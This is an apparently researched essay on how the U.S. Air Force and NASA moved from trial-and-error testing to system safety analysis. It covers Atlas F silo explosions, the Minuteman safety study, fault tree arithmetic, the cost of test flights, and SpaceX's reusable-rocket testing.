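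The board called the basic cause an error of judgment by the crew, because opening the valve earlier would have kept the pressure safe. That is probably true, but it resembles the old verdicts of pilot error. The crew had to choose between more oxygen in the silo and more pressure in the missile, and the designers had left the supporting cables where the valve could spray them. Engineers knew that extreme cold makes many steels brittle. To find the hazard, someone needed to ask what the valve would spray if the platform stopped partway, which is a reasonable question about any lift. The seven failed rehearsals were also a reason to stop loading oxygen there until the lift and other equipment worked.

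Contractors had just finished improvements to a missile silo at Altus Air Force Base, Oklahoma, and a rehearsal on 14 May 1964 was supposed to show that it was ready to return to service. Rapid oxygen loading was almost complete when sensors detected oxygen in the silo. The crew began draining the missile, but a fire had started. The fog system did not work because its water valve failed to open. The silo exploded about 40 minutes after the first warning. According to AllThingsAtlas Historical Center's *577th SMS*, the blast tore the 75-ton concrete doors off their hinges and threw them about 20 feet.

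Investigators could not prove the cause, but the most likely one was that the oxygen pipe on the silo side did not line up with the pipe on the platform. Both pipes could have been sound on their own. The contractor had noticed alignment problems, and its records listed them as corrected. The danger was therefore known before the accident, and the failure was in checking the repair. A trial with a harmless cold liquid might have revealed the leak.

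### Sorting the causes

| Loss | Broken part | Where parts met | Procedure | Crew decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vandenberg, December 1960 | Brake | Lift perhaps not designed to lower a full missile | Unknown | None reported |
| Chico, May 1962 | Blocked vent and valve | Perhaps unsafe material near oxygen | Unknown | Unknown |
| Walker, June 1963 | Perhaps filter bolts | None identified | No sampling of oxygen | None reported |
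| Walker, February 1964 | None at the start | Fuel line, generator and valve wiring | No checklist for the spill | Switched off the "nonessential" circuit |
| Walker, March 1964 | Lift stopped | Oxygen valve could spray the cables | Repairs with oxygen still on board | Kept the valve closed |
| Altus, May 1964 | Fog system's water valve | Misaligned oxygen pipes | Repair not properly checked | None reported |

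A broken or blocked part might fully explain any of the first three losses, but it cannot explain the last three, in which something that worked acceptably by itself became dangerous because of what was next to it. The two crew decisions mattered, but neither would have destroyed a silo without the hazards already in its design.

This supports Leveson's claim that many missile losses involved interface hazards, though six accidents are a small sample and two of them are poorly explained. It also shows why the definition of the system matters. The Air Force Safety Agency's definition includes people, procedures and buildings as well as equipment. But the Air Force's first safety requirement for whole missile systems covered work only up to installation and checkout, so even on the missiles it applied to, contractors could meet it without studying the routine rehearsals that crews would run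 afterward.

### What Air Force engineers already knew

In 1963 the U.S. Air Force published *Missile Weapon System Design Briefs*, 41 short notes on design faults in missiles and their bases. Its Missile Safety Division compiled them because companies were not learning enough from one another's mistakes, despite several attempts to set up an information exchange.

One brief concerned revolving doors at the bottom of staircases. Someone who fell down the stairs could land in the moving door, and one person had died this way. The stairs and the door each worked as intended, but putting them together was a mistake.

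Another brief described an extremely reliable subsystem. Engineers connected it to the missile through cables shared with other subsystems and through several plugs in a row. This reduced its reliability by "more than one order of magnitude", which presumably means it became more than ten times as likely to fail.

A subsystem can be less reliable in the full system than in testing, even if every connection is good. Suppose the subsystem fails once in 1,000 uses, and its signals pass through ten connections that each fail just as rarely. The chance that all 11 items work is 0.999 to the 11th power, or about 98.9 percent. The subsystem and its connections together therefore fail about 11 times in 1,000 uses, while a bench test of the subsystem alone would still show one failure in 1,000.

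The shared plugs were also a safety problem because they had firing wires on neighboring pins, and a short circuit could pass current between them. A different brief described a cruise missile that was destroyed in flight because switching on one component sent stray current through the ground wiring and set off another component.

In a third case, a silo lift could start while the door above was closed and crush the missile against it. The engineers added an interlock that kept the lift from running until the door was open. The brief mentions no crushed missile, so they may have found this danger before it caused an accident.

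Several briefs closely resemble the Atlas F accidents:

- Fuel and oxygen pipes ran through the same area, where leaks could combine into a gel that explodes on impact.
- Diesel generators had nothing beneath them to stop leaking fuel from reaching oxygen equipment on lower levels.
- A short circuit in a cable could activate a component that would cause a major accident.
- Some filters allowed oxygen or fuel to flow in both directions, which washed trapped dirt back into the pipes.

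The Air Force sent 10 copies of the briefs to Strategic Air Command and 20 to its office at the company that built Atlas. Three of the four Atlas F silos that exploded did so in 1964, after the briefs came out, so the engineers could have known about these kinds of danger beforehand. But the briefs were a general warning to designers, not a search of silos already in service, and they did not describe the exact faults that destroyed these silos.

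The briefs also partly support trial and error, because many of the lessons came from accidents and breakdowns. By a loose count, about a third concern interfaces. Most of the rest describe ordinary faults in parts, such as rubber seals cut during installation and valves warped by welding. Better tests of individual parts would have caught many of these. In one case, builders used off-the-shelf valves in a propellant system without testing them for the job, then had to refit many of them.

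### When engineers looked and still missed it

The first launch of a Titan II from a silo, on 16 February 1963, shows that looking for a danger is not always enough. Umbilical cables supplied the missile with electricity until liftoff. As the missile rose, steel cords fixed to the silo wall were supposed to tighten and release the cables' plugs. During an inspection two days before the planned launch, engineers from Martin, which built the missile, agreed that the metal rings holding the cords looked too weak. They called the company's Denver office, which recalculated the loads and reassured them.

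At launch the cords snapped before they could release three of the plugs on the second stage. The rising missile tore the plugs out along with pieces of its skin, leaving about three feet of wiring hanging from its side. Because the plugs had not separated properly, the missile's circuits switched back to ground power, as if it were still in the silo. It spun without guidance and broke up at 18,000 feet. The range safety officer tried to destroy it, but the same fault had disabled the destruct system. The second stage fell into the sea, and the wind happened to carry the poisonous propellant vapor away from land.

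The engineers had noticed the suspicious part in advance. They analyzed whether the rings were strong enough and got the wrong answer. If they had also analyzed what would happen if a plug stayed attached, they would have found the larger hazard, that one stuck plug could disable the guidance and the destruct system at once. The Titan I that exploded in August 1959 had already shown the danger of ground signals reaching a missile that had left its pad. After the 1963 launch, engineers replaced the rigid rings with flexible bars, and the problem did not return.

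Other Titan II faults were harder to foresee. The small gas generator that drove the second stage's pumps passed its ground tests in a chamber that simulated the air at 70,000 feet, which engineers assumed was close enough to flight conditions. In flight, the generator started at 250,000 feet, where it held too little air to keep particles from clogging its oxidizer passages. The problem appeared only in flight, causing significant trouble on three of the first 20 flights. Engineers solved it with a disc that sealed ordinary air inside the generator until ignition.

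A leak in the Titan II's tanks took even longer to appear. Tiny amounts of oxidizer escaped through holes that the factory's tests could not detect, then combined with the humid air of the silo to form nitric acid. The acid corroded the metal and enlarged the holes. No test flight had required a missile to stand full for months, so the problem appeared only in operational silos, in 1963. The Air Force recalled 17 of 60 missiles. A chemist could have predicted the acid, but only if someone had first suspected that the tanks leaked.

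Engineers could test the whole system without risking an explosion. On 11 February 1963, engineers at Vandenberg filled a Titan II with water, pulled it down or sideways on its springs with chains, and released it to imitate the shock of a nearby nuclear blast. The tests led to major changes at every Titan II site, including locks to stop the dampers on the missile's supports from coming loose during a launch.

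Atlas crews eventually did something similar. According to Kane, the Air Force changed the rehearsal procedure to use liquid nitrogen, which is as cold as liquid oxygen but does not feed a fire. He was unsure of the date, but the Altus crew was still loading oxygen in May 1964, so the change probably came after that. Rehearsals with nitrogen could still reveal a misaligned pipe or a jammed lift, but not contaminated oxygen.

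## Whether the accidents came before the requirements

When the first Atlas F silo exploded in June 1963, the Air Force had already been requiring system safety work on its ballistic missiles for more than a year. The order of these events is a better test of Leveson's account than later recollections are.

The table lists the dates of the requirements alongside the main ground accidents. Most of the requirement dates come from the Air Force Safety Agency's handbook, which is a secondhand source for the 1960s.

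| Date | Analysis or requirement | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Safety analysis for the X-20 (Dyna-Soar) | |
| March 1960 | | Atlas explodes during propellant loading |
| June 1960 | Defense Department directive on nuclear weapon safety | |
| July 1960 | System safety office at the Ballistic Missile Division | |
| December 1960 | | Titan I silo at Vandenberg |
| September 1961 | Report on Minuteman's safety | |
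| April 1962 | BSD Exhibit 62-41 | |
| May 1962 | | Titan I silo at Chico |
| Autumn 1962 | Minuteman contract includes system safety | |
| June 1963 | | First Atlas F silo |
| September 1963 | MIL-S-38130 | |
| February–May 1964 | | Three more Atlas F silos |
| June 1966 | MIL-S-38130A | |
| January 1967 | | Apollo fire |
| July 1969 | MIL-STD-882 | |

BSD Exhibit 62-41 was the first safety specification for whole missile systems. The handbook dates it to April 1960 on one page and to April 1962 on the next, with a second edition that October. The later date is almost certainly right, because BSD stands for Ballistic Systems Division, a name the Air Force's missile organization took only in 1961. The exhibit's number also seems to begin with the year, since a Minuteman safety document of June 1962 cites another exhibit numbered 62-16.

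In the autumn of 1962 the director of the Minuteman program made system safety a deliverable item, so the contractor had to deliver safety analyses to the Air Force as well as hardware. The handbook links this contract to a "BSD Exhibit 6282", which may be a misprint for 62-41 or a separate document for Minuteman.

In September 1963, the Air Force issued MIL-S-38130, which extended the requirement to aircraft, spacecraft and electronic systems. MIL-STD-882 extended it to all the armed services in July 1969 and covered a system's whole life. The Defense Department revised the standard in 1977, 1984, 1993 and 2000. The current edition appears to be MIL-STD-882E of 2012. According to Document Center's *MIL-STD-882*, it covers hazards in hardware and software from design to disposal.

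### What the Atlas F explosions can explain

All four Atlas F explosions happened after both Exhibit 62-41 and the Minuteman contract. They therefore cannot be the reason the Air Force began to require system safety, although they are the main example in Leveson's account.

The accidents might explain why the requirement spread, but the first explosion came only three months before MIL-S-38130, and the Air Force probably needed longer than that to draft a specification for every kind of system it bought. The Naval Aviation Safety Center, which had no Atlas silos, was also among the first to promote an aircraft specification that the services could share, modeled on Exhibit 62-41.

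The other three explosions are more likely to have influenced the 1966 revision. In that edition the Air Force added a phase for modernizing and refitting systems already in service, and the silo at Altus had exploded just after contractors finished improving it. That explosion may have prompted the new phase, but nothing in the handbook links them.

Counting the explosions as failures of the new method would be equally unfair, because engineers had designed the Atlas F and its silos before the exhibit came out in April 1962.

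Earlier accidents may still have contributed to the requirements. An Atlas exploded in March 1960, four months before the Ballistic Missile Division opened its safety office, and a Titan I fell in its silo that December, 16 months before the exhibit. Many missiles had also exploded in flight tests. Gordon may have meant these earlier losses when he cited missile accidents in 1964. But his reference list also includes a Boeing safety analysis of Minuteman dated 21 March 1962, shortly before the exhibit. At least one contractor was already doing this kind of work, so the Air Force was partly making existing practice a requirement.

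### Fear of an unintended launch

The best contemporary evidence of why officials wanted analysis in advance concerns a launch that nobody had ordered. It is in the Air Force Ballistic Systems Division's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961), which gives the findings of a committee of scientists and engineers that studied Minuteman that summer under James Fletcher, who later ran NASA.

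The committee observed that a ship's safety devices preserve the history of naval accidents, which fairly describes what fly-fix-fly leaves behind. It argued that the risks of missile systems were "too great to wait for experience to show up deficiencies". This is close to the judgment that Leveson attributes to the Defense Department, and it appears in a document written for officials and dated before the first requirement. However, the committee was worried about an unintended launch and did not base its argument on silo explosions.

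The committee had particular reasons to worry about Minuteman. About 1,000 wires ran from each launch control center into a network that joined a squadron of 50 missiles, and the committee compared the arrangement to one big digital computer. A single fault or pair of officers might launch all 50. Nobody had operated a system like this, so past accidents offered little guidance on how the equipment could go wrong.

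The Defense Department already had a directive on nuclear weapon safety, dated 10 June 1960. The committee thought the Air Force more than met it, apart from concerns about fire in the silo and intruders reaching the warhead. But the committee considered the directive itself inadequate for Minuteman, because it dealt mainly with human error and simple mechanical failures.

The directive also scheduled safety studies too late. All but one came in the last 90 days before a system entered service, when, the committee wrote, officials could correct procedures but had no time to change machines. Under concurrency, most of these studies needed to start about three years ahead. A major change could take two years to pass through testing and the change board, while new wings of missiles were due to enter service every three months.

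The committee believed that engineers could have included all its suggested safety features two or three years earlier, when they first conceived the system. Hindsight may have made that look easier than it was, but the committee's view is still a separate argument for early analysis that doesn't depend on any accident. Concurrency made late repairs slow and expensive, so engineers had to look for hazards sooner.

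The committee's main recommendation was a lock on every missile that would stay shut until an enabling order arrived by a route independent of the launch commands. It also recommended continuous monitoring of the decoder wheel, a mechanical part that checked the launch code. During the inquiry, the committee found a dangerous defect in the system for alerting bomber crews and reported it to Air Force headquarters. By December 1961, Strategic Air Command and General Schriever were exchanging messages about the effect of the resulting changes on Minuteman.

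The study had at least two motives, safety and flexibility, and flexibility may have come first. Pentagon memos about Minuteman from late 1960 and the spring of 1961 carry the heading "flexibility", meaning the ability to fire a few missiles instead of 50 and to choose among targets. "Safety" was added to the heading in July 1961. The committee still valued tests, but it wanted them to reveal the unexpected, whereas contractors often used them to confirm a calculated number.

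### What came from aviation

Fear of an unintended launch explains the Minuteman contract better than it explains Exhibit 62-41. The exhibit covered injuries and damage on every Air Force ballistic missile, and the Ballistic Missile Division had opened its safety office a year before the committee met.

Much of the exhibit's content resembles what aviation safety engineers had been asking for since 1946. Stieglitz wanted a specialist group to design safety in, and the exhibit required contractors to write a plan for doing so. The Air Force's safety staff had also analyzed the X-20 in 1958, because its pilot would face unusual problems of escape and rescue. After the missile specification was extended to include aircraft, Major George Haviland explained it in an *Aerospace Safety* magazine article that Gordon cites. The International System Safety Society lists Haviland as its president for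 1964–65, so the officers who promoted the requirement had close ties to the new profession that depended on it.

This is evidence of where the ideas came from, not of why the Air Force adopted them in 1962 after leaving them largely unused for 16 years. Nuclear missiles are the most plausible reason for the timing, because some had exploded and officials feared that one might go off without an order. Knowing the reason for the July 1960 decision to open the safety office would help separate these motives, but the handbook doesn't give one.

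### What contractors had to do

Under Exhibit 62-41 a contractor had to write a safety plan and submit its methods to the Air Force for approval. Its engineers then had to look for hazards, sort them by severity, and deal with them in a set order of preference:

1. Change the design to minimize the hazard.
2. Add a safety device.
3. Add a warning device.
4. Write a special procedure.

The remedies are ordered by how much each depends on people. A good design works even when no one is paying attention, while a warning works only if someone notices it and responds correctly, and a procedure works only if people follow it every time. The Defense Department kept this order for decades, and its *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993) lists the same four steps.

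The hazard classes ran from "safe" to "catastrophic", which meant severe damage to the system or multiple injuries or deaths. They covered only severity at first, and the 1977 revision added standard categories for likelihood. *A Guide to DoD System Safety Processes and Organizations* (Hormuth, 1977) puts the largest acceptable chance of a catastrophic event at one in a million, per hour for equipment that runs continuously and per use for equipment such as a switch. The limit for a marginal hazard, which might cause a minor injury, is one in 100.

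The kerosene leak that began one of the explosions at Walker Air Force Base shows how the method would have worked if engineers had applied it while designing the silo.

The plan would first make someone responsible for the joint between the silo's pipes and the moving platform. That person would ask what remained in each pipe when the joint separated, and would find that the fuel line might not be empty. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) uses nearly the same example of a hazard: fuel in an undesired place. Because a generator was running nearby and the missile above was full of liquid oxygen, the engineers would class a spill as catastrophic.

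Next they would work down the list. They might reroute the line so that it emptied itself before the platform moved. If that was impossible, they could fit a valve that closed as the pipes parted. The next option would be a detector for kerosene vapor, and the last would be to have the crew drain the line by hand before each rehearsal.

The Air Force's remedies were draining by hand, the fourth choice, and a new valve, the second. Repairs after an accident tend to start near the bottom of the list because the silo is already built and a new instruction can reach it in days. In discussing Minuteman, the Fletcher committee had also said that machines take longer to change than procedures.

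Under the exhibit, engineers could put other design requirements ahead of safety, and the handbook describes safety as competing with other disciplines. Practice also did not change at once. *WS-133A Tactical Base Safety Standards, Minimum* (1962), a document for the teams preparing Minuteman's bases, dates from two months after the exhibit. It consists largely of rules for workers, who had to wear hard hats, keep cigarettes 100 feet from a missile, and check for thunderstorms within five miles before unloading one. Some items were safety devices, such as six pins that had to be in place before a crew lowered a missile into its silo. Under "program plan", the document has only a note that the text would follow.

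These rules were sensible, and many probably came from earlier accidents. But they were instructions for working around dangers that the design left in place.

### Fault trees

The Minuteman contractors needed a way to study an event that had never happened. Bell Telephone Laboratories provided one in its *Launch Control Safety Study* of 15 September 1962. Bell engineers had sat on the Fletcher committee, which had asked for a continuing study of how the launch system could fail, so the method very probably grew out of the committee's fear of such failures.

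A fault tree begins with the unwanted event at the top. Engineers ask what could cause it directly, then what could cause each of those causes, and continue until they reach failures whose frequency they can estimate. An "or" junction links an event to causes that are each enough to produce it, while an "and" junction links it to causes that must all be present together. For rare and unrelated events, engineers add the probabilities at an "or" and multiply them at an "and".

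Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, written about 1963 for a later version of Minuteman, groups the possible causes of an unintended launch into three main branches. A fault could start the launch sequence from the beginning. A fault could also start it partway through, after other failures had completed the earlier steps. Or separate failures could open the silo and fire the engine without the launch sequence running.

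A much smaller fault tree, with invented numbers, shows the arithmetic. Suppose a missile's engine can ignite without an order in only two ways. Either a false launch command arrives while the missile's lock is stuck open, or stray current reaches the igniter while a safety switch is stuck in the armed position.

| Initiating event | Chance per year | Protection | Share of time it is out of action | Chance of ignition per year |
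|---|---|---|---|---|
| False launch command | 1 in 1,000 | Lock | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Stray current | 1 in 10,000 | Safety switch | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The total is 1.1 in a million per missile per year. For the 600 missiles then planned, that gives about one chance in 150 of an unintended ignition over ten years. The tree also shows that the false command accounts for ten-elevenths of the risk, so a better safety switch would barely reduce it.

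How long a failure goes unnoticed matters as much as how often it happens. Boeing's engineers had to assume that a fault lasted 48 hours if normal maintenance detected and repaired it, or the whole interval between maintenance checks if nothing in the system could detect it. Suppose the lock sticks open once every 48,000 hours, or about every five and a half years. With monitoring, it is out of action for 48 hours in 48,000, which gives the one in 1,000 in the table. If crews check it only once a year, it is out of action for 8,760 hours in 48,000, or about 18 percent of the time. That makes a launch by false command about 180 times as likely, which helps to explain why the committee wanted to monitor the decoder wheel continuously.

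### One cause for two failures

Multiplying failure probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose a missile's launch command and the signal that opens its lock travel through the same cable, and that damage to the cable sends both signals at once every 100,000 years on average.

Write *c* for a false command from some other cause, *l* for a lock stuck open from some other cause, and *K* for the damaged cable. A launch by false command now requires:

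(*c* or *K*) and (*l* or *K*)

If *K* happens, both brackets are true and nothing else matters. The expression therefore simplifies to:

(*c* and *l*) or *K*

The damaged cable now sits just under the top of the tree instead of at the bottom, and it can cause an ignition without a second failure. Its probability of one in 100,000 adds directly to the total, which rises from 1.1 to 11.1 in a million. The chance of an unintended ignition across the force in ten years rises from about one in 150 to about one in 16, even though the cable damage is 100 times rarer than a false command from another cause. An engineer who added the cable's probability to each branch and then multiplied the branches as before would get barely more than one in a million and miss nearly all the danger.

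Minuteman's designers faced this problem. Firing commands, safety commands and maintenance signals shared a cable, and the committee considered the possible failures almost impossible to analyze. An enabling order sent by a separate route would make a shared failure much less likely.

The committee also objected to treating the actions of people in similar surroundings as independent events, and pointed out that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers come in spurts. Requiring two officers to each turn a key gave less protection than multiplying their individual probabilities of error would suggest if the same false alarm or the same long, dull duty affected both. The committee proposed a simple barrier to keep the officers from seeing each other during a launch.

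Boeing's ground rules took some account of these problems. Contractors had to include noise and stray signals in the cables, both in normal use and after cable failures. They also had to assume that every part a fault had to pass through would work, which made the results more pessimistic. But the contractors treated failures as random and assumed that workers had connected and operated the system properly. A fault tree built on those rules could easily omit a crew switching off the wrong circuit.

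More fundamentally, the committee thought the chance that engineers had overlooked the worst failure was probably much higher than the very small probabilities they quoted. Suppose a fault tree puts the chance of a launch at one in ten billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that it lacks a branch, and the missing branch would carry a one in 100 chance of a launch. The true chance is then at least one in 100,000, however carefully the engineers analyzed the other branches. Fault trees are more useful for finding a shared cable or an unmonitored lock than for proving that a launch is practically impossible.

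### One buyer, many contractors

In 1946 Stieglitz could only urge manufacturers to set up safety groups, but by 1962 the Air Force could require them to, because it was the only customer for its missiles and wrote the contracts.

Boeing's Minuteman contract required fault tree analysis, and Boeing had to combine the work of seven companies, including itself. Each company prepared fault trees for the equipment it supplied, such as an engine or the guidance system, along with data on how often the parts failed. Their engineers were to meet every month and submit results to the Air Force every quarter. The companies had to hand over even trade secrets, but Boeing had to omit any marked as such from the published volumes. Any company could recommend a change to the missile, and the Air Force decided whether to make it.

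An ordinary exchange of information among rivals would not have worked as well as a contract, and several attempts to set one up among the missile companies had already failed. A contract also removed one reason to skimp on safety. If every bidder had to include the same safety work in its price, no company could win by leaving it out, and the government paid for it.

The Defense Department later made this routine. Under the 1977 standard, a company that had to prepare a safety plan submitted it with its bid. Once officials approved the plan, they attached it to the contract, which legally bound the company to follow it. The department told its agencies to apply the standard to every major system they bought, and to smaller purchases if the hazards justified it. Even a military specification for a seat, *MIL-S-85510(AS)*, requires the manufacturer to run a system safety program.

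This power depended on the buyer's willingness to use it. The Air Force wanted safe missiles, but it also wanted them on alert quickly, and its instructions were to have the first Minuteman ready by July 1962. The Fletcher committee recommended adopting any safety measure that did not reduce the usefulness of the force, but acknowledged that nobody had yet settled how to balance safety and usefulness when they conflicted. The officials who imposed the safety requirements could also relax them. From 1969 they had explicit permission to "tailor" the requirements to each program, which spared small projects a great deal of paperwork but also made it possible to drop something important.

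### The Apollo fire

NASA's case better fits the explanation that accidents led to the requirements. On 27 January 1967, a fire in an Apollo spacecraft killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a launch rehearsal at Cape Kennedy, Florida. The rocket held no propellant, so planners had not treated the test as hazardous. But the cabin was full of pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, which makes materials that burn slowly in air burn fiercely. The hatch opened inward, so the rising pressure held it shut.

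Like the Atlas F explosions, the Apollo 1 fire happened during a rehearsal on the ground and resulted from a combination of conditions. The oxygen, the flammable materials, the wiring and the hatch had each seemed acceptable, but together they turned what was probably an electrical fault into a fatal accident.

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which developed the Saturn rockets, began its system safety program in early 1967, according to Farish's *The development of the Saturn system safety program*. The program covered the first two flights of the Saturn V, the rocket that would carry astronauts to the Moon. That year NASA also put Jerome Lederer, from the Flight Safety Foundation, in charge of safety for its crewed flights.

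The timing alone does not prove that the Apollo 1 fire caused Marshall to start its program. But NASA could have adopted system safety more than two years before the fire. Samuel Phillips, who had run Minuteman when the Air Force wrote safety analysis into its contract, had been directing Apollo since 1964 and knew how to impose the method. By 1968 the president of the System Safety Society came from NASA.

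## Whether the cost of each test forced the change

Cost also partly explains why the Air Force moved away from trial and error. Each test flight used up a missile, even if the flight succeeded. The Air Force could afford enough flights to find the common faults, but far too few to show that the rare ones were gone.

### The price of a flight

*Atlas A*, an entry in the online Encyclopedia Astronautica, puts the cost of one Atlas at $1.8 million in 1965 dollars, a figure that covers all models from A to F. This is the price of the missile alone, without the launch crew, the pad, the tracking stations or any share of the $2.23 billion the entry gives for development. A test flight therefore cost more than $1.8 million, and the first few missiles probably cost more than the average.

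The F-104A, a supersonic fighter of the same years, cost about $1.7 million, but it could usually be flown again after a test. According to *Lockheed F-104 Starfighter PDF eBook & Flight Manuals*, a bookseller's page, one of the 17 preproduction aircraft made 1,439 flights between 1956 and 1975. Spread over those flights, $1.7 million comes to about $1,200 per flight, before fuel and maintenance. Most of the 17 later became standard F-104As. Test aircraft were still sometimes lost, and both original prototypes crashed.

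Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote in 1964 that missiles "don't come home like airplanes". Engineers partly got around this by flying missile components on a modified F-94 jet, whose pilot landed and reported how the parts had performed.

However, the 49 Atlas D test missiles, at $1.8 million each, come to about $88 million, or only 4 percent of the development cost. Most of the money went to engineers, factories, test stands and other things the program needed regardless of how many missiles it flew.

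### How many flights a proof would take

Suppose a missile has a true reliability of *R*, and each flight is independent of the others. The chance that *n* flights in a row succeed is *R*^*n*. To claim a reliability of at least *R* with confidence *C*, engineers need a run of successes so long that a missile no better than *R* would manage it with a probability of at most 1 − *C*:

*R*^*n* ≤ 1 − *C*

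Taking logarithms gives the number of flights:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln *R*, rounded up

Demonstrating 99 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence takes 299 flights without a failure. Demonstrating 99.9 percent takes 2,995. Design briefs that the U.S. Air Force published in 1963 include a table of such numbers, to warn engineers against specifying a high reliability without knowing what it would take to demonstrate. The table gives 3,024 instead of 2,995, probably because of rounded logarithms.

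In *Missile Hearings 16 May 1961* (1961), Major General Thomas Gerrity, who ran the Air Force's missile programs, told Congress that Atlas production would peak at 14 missiles a month. That rate and the $1.8 million price show what each proof would have required:

| Reliability to show | Flights without a failure | Cost of the missiles | Time to build them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | $52 million | 2 months |
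| 95% | 59 | $106 million | 4 months |
| 99% | 299 | $538 million | 21 months |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | $5.4 billion | 18 years |

Gerrity's plans called for 287 Titans of both models, including those meant for war. Proving 99 percent reliability would have taken 299 flights, 12 more than the number of missiles planned. Even the whole Atlas family, including its satellite launchers, had flown only 576 times by August 2004, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day of the Atlas*, and 99 of those flights had failed.

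The actual test programs could prove much less. If all 49 Atlas D flights had succeeded, they would have supported a reliability of 94 percent. Minuteman's planners expected to use about 70 development missiles, and 70 flights without a failure would have supported 96 percent.

The real position was worse than the table suggests. A single failure raises the 299 flights to 473. A missile that really is 99 percent reliable also has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 299 flights without a failure, so it would usually fail the test. And the count assumes a fixed design, so a strict statistician would start again after each repair. (Growth curves give credit for repairs, but only by assuming how much the repairs helped.)

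The cost of each test therefore mattered most for rare failures. The Air Force could not have afforded enough test flights to find a fault that ruins one flight in 1,000.

### Whether the Air Force acted as if missiles were too expensive to lose

*Findings Resulting from Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, describes an Air Force that cared more about saving time than about conserving test missiles.

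The clearest case is a fault in the engine's turbopump that began destroying missiles in late 1957. In February 1958 the Army stopped flying Jupiter until it had corrected the pumps. It resumed in May and lost no more missiles to that fault. The Air Force kept flying Atlas and Thor. That May it arranged to fit a better bearing retainer to engines still in production, but not to those in finished missiles. After two more losses, it sent the remaining pumps and engines back to the factory. The auditors concluded that the Air Force could have saved one Atlas and one Thor without delaying its tests.

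The Air Force could also have learned more before flying by running captive tests, in which engineers fire the engines of a complete missile while it is held down on a stand. The original plan for Thor was to start flying two months after the first captive test. But the Air Force brought the flights forward by seven months, and the test stands were ten months late, partly because officials and the contractor argued over who would pay for them. As a result, Thor flew 16 months before its first captive test. The Army captive-tested every Jupiter before launch and had better results in flight.

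The auditors were looking for weaknesses, and the Air Force had refused them many records. Jupiter also benefited from the earlier Jupiter A flights, so captive testing does not explain all of its advantage. Still, if the Air Force had been giving up fly-fix-fly because each missile cost too much, it probably would not have launched missiles with a known fault.

The timing also doesn't fit this explanation. Money was tightest in 1956 and 1957. Neufeld writes that Schriever's staff cut their request for fiscal 1958 from $1.672 billion to $1.335 billion, partly by dropping 40 Atlas missiles and curtailing tests of Titan's nose cone. Greenwood writes that the government lifted the restrictions and greatly increased funding after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. By 1960 the Air Force was spending about $2 billion a year on ballistic missiles. It first required system safety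 work on whole missiles in 1962, well after the worst of the shortage.

A shortage of money could even delay a safer design. In March 1959 Schriever's old division recommended that Titan switch to propellants that could stay in the missile, which would end the dangerous loading of liquid oxygen before each launch. Air Force headquarters did not approve the change until November. Officials told GAO informally that the main obstacle was finding about $163 million for it.

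### Getting more from fewer flights

The cost of flights does help explain several other changes in how engineers worked, including the growth of ground testing. A valve or a pump can run thousands of times on a bench, so engineers could prove high reliability for a part even when they could not for a whole missile.

Another was redundancy, which the 1963 design briefs recommend as sometimes cheaper than proof. Suppose a component passes 99 tests in a row, which supports a reliability of 97 percent. If engineers install two, and either can do the job, both fail in 0.03 × 0.03 of cases, or nine in 10,000, so the pair is 99.91 percent reliable. Proving that by testing the pair as a unit would take more than 3,300 tests. But a single fault that disables both components, as with Minuteman's shared cable, would eliminate most of the saving.

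A third change was all-up testing, in which every stage is live on the first flight. Minuteman was tested this way in February 1961, and Gerrity told Congress that its successful first flight was unique in the history of ballistic missiles.

In a simple model of a three-stage rocket, all-up testing, which flies every stage live from the first flight, saves two flights however many stages are faulty. Suppose two of the stages each contain a fault that ends the first flight on which that stage is live. Engineers who add one live stage at a time need five flights, three to test the stages and two to repeat the failures. With all-up testing, they need only three, because the first two flights fail and the third succeeds.

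The model omits the difficulty of diagnosing failures, which had deterred the Atlas planners. Engineers know where to look for a fault when only one stage is new, but when everything is new, they may repair the wrong part and lose the next rocket to the same fault. All-up testing therefore relies on analysis and ground tests to have already removed most of the faults, and on instruments to identify the rest. If this approach fails, the engineers also lose two expensive upper stages, possibly without learning anything from them.

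NASA made the same bet on a much larger scale. In 1963 George Mueller, who had joined NASA from Space Technology Laboratories, decided that the first Saturn V would fly with all three stages live. Wernher von Braun's engineers, who were building the rocket, had planned to add live stages gradually. A Saturn V cost more than $100 million, and NASA had promised to reach the Moon by the end of the decade.

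The first Saturn V flew successfully on 9 November 1967. The second, in April 1968, shook violently. One second-stage engine failed, and crossed wires then shut down a working engine. Later the third-stage engine failed to restart. NASA traced the faults, tested the repairs on the ground, and put three astronauts on the third Saturn V, which took them around the Moon that December. Even two perfect flights would have shown only that the rocket was at least 22 percent reliable, at 95 percent confidence, so NASA's trust in it had to come almost entirely from analysis and ground tests.

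### When losing rockets became affordable again

If expensive tests pushed engineers away from trial and error, cheaper tests should bring them back. SpaceX is the best case for checking this. According to Spires, it won a place in the military launch market by arguing that efficiency and reusable rockets would lower costs.

SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times between 2006 and 2008. On the third flight, the first stage still produced a little thrust after it separated and hit the second stage. Ground tests had not shown the problem because air pressure at sea level masked the leftover thrust. The engineers lengthened the delay before separation, and the next rocket reached orbit eight weeks later. Trial and error worked only because SpaceX had enough money for a fourth flight, and Musk has said that the company could not have afforded another failure.

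With its next rocket, Falcon 9, SpaceX made some tests almost free by practicing landings with first stages that had already done their job for a paying customer. These stages would otherwise have fallen into the sea, as other companies' stages did, so a crash cost SpaceX little extra. The first successful landing came in December 2015, after several crashes. By the end of 2025 Falcon 9 had flown more than 500 times, enough for engineers to measure failure rates of around one in 100 directly.

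Starship, a much larger rocket that SpaceX hopes to reuse completely, is the clearest return to fly-fix-fly. The company launched 11 between April 2023 and October 2025. The first tore apart the concrete under its pad, spun out of control and broke up about four minutes after liftoff. On the fifth flight, the launch tower caught the returning booster in mechanical arms. The seventh, eighth and ninth flights, in the first half of 2025, were the first to use a redesigned upper stage, and all three lost it. The tenth and eleventh went well. Atlas had followed the same pattern with its Series D and Series E missiles.

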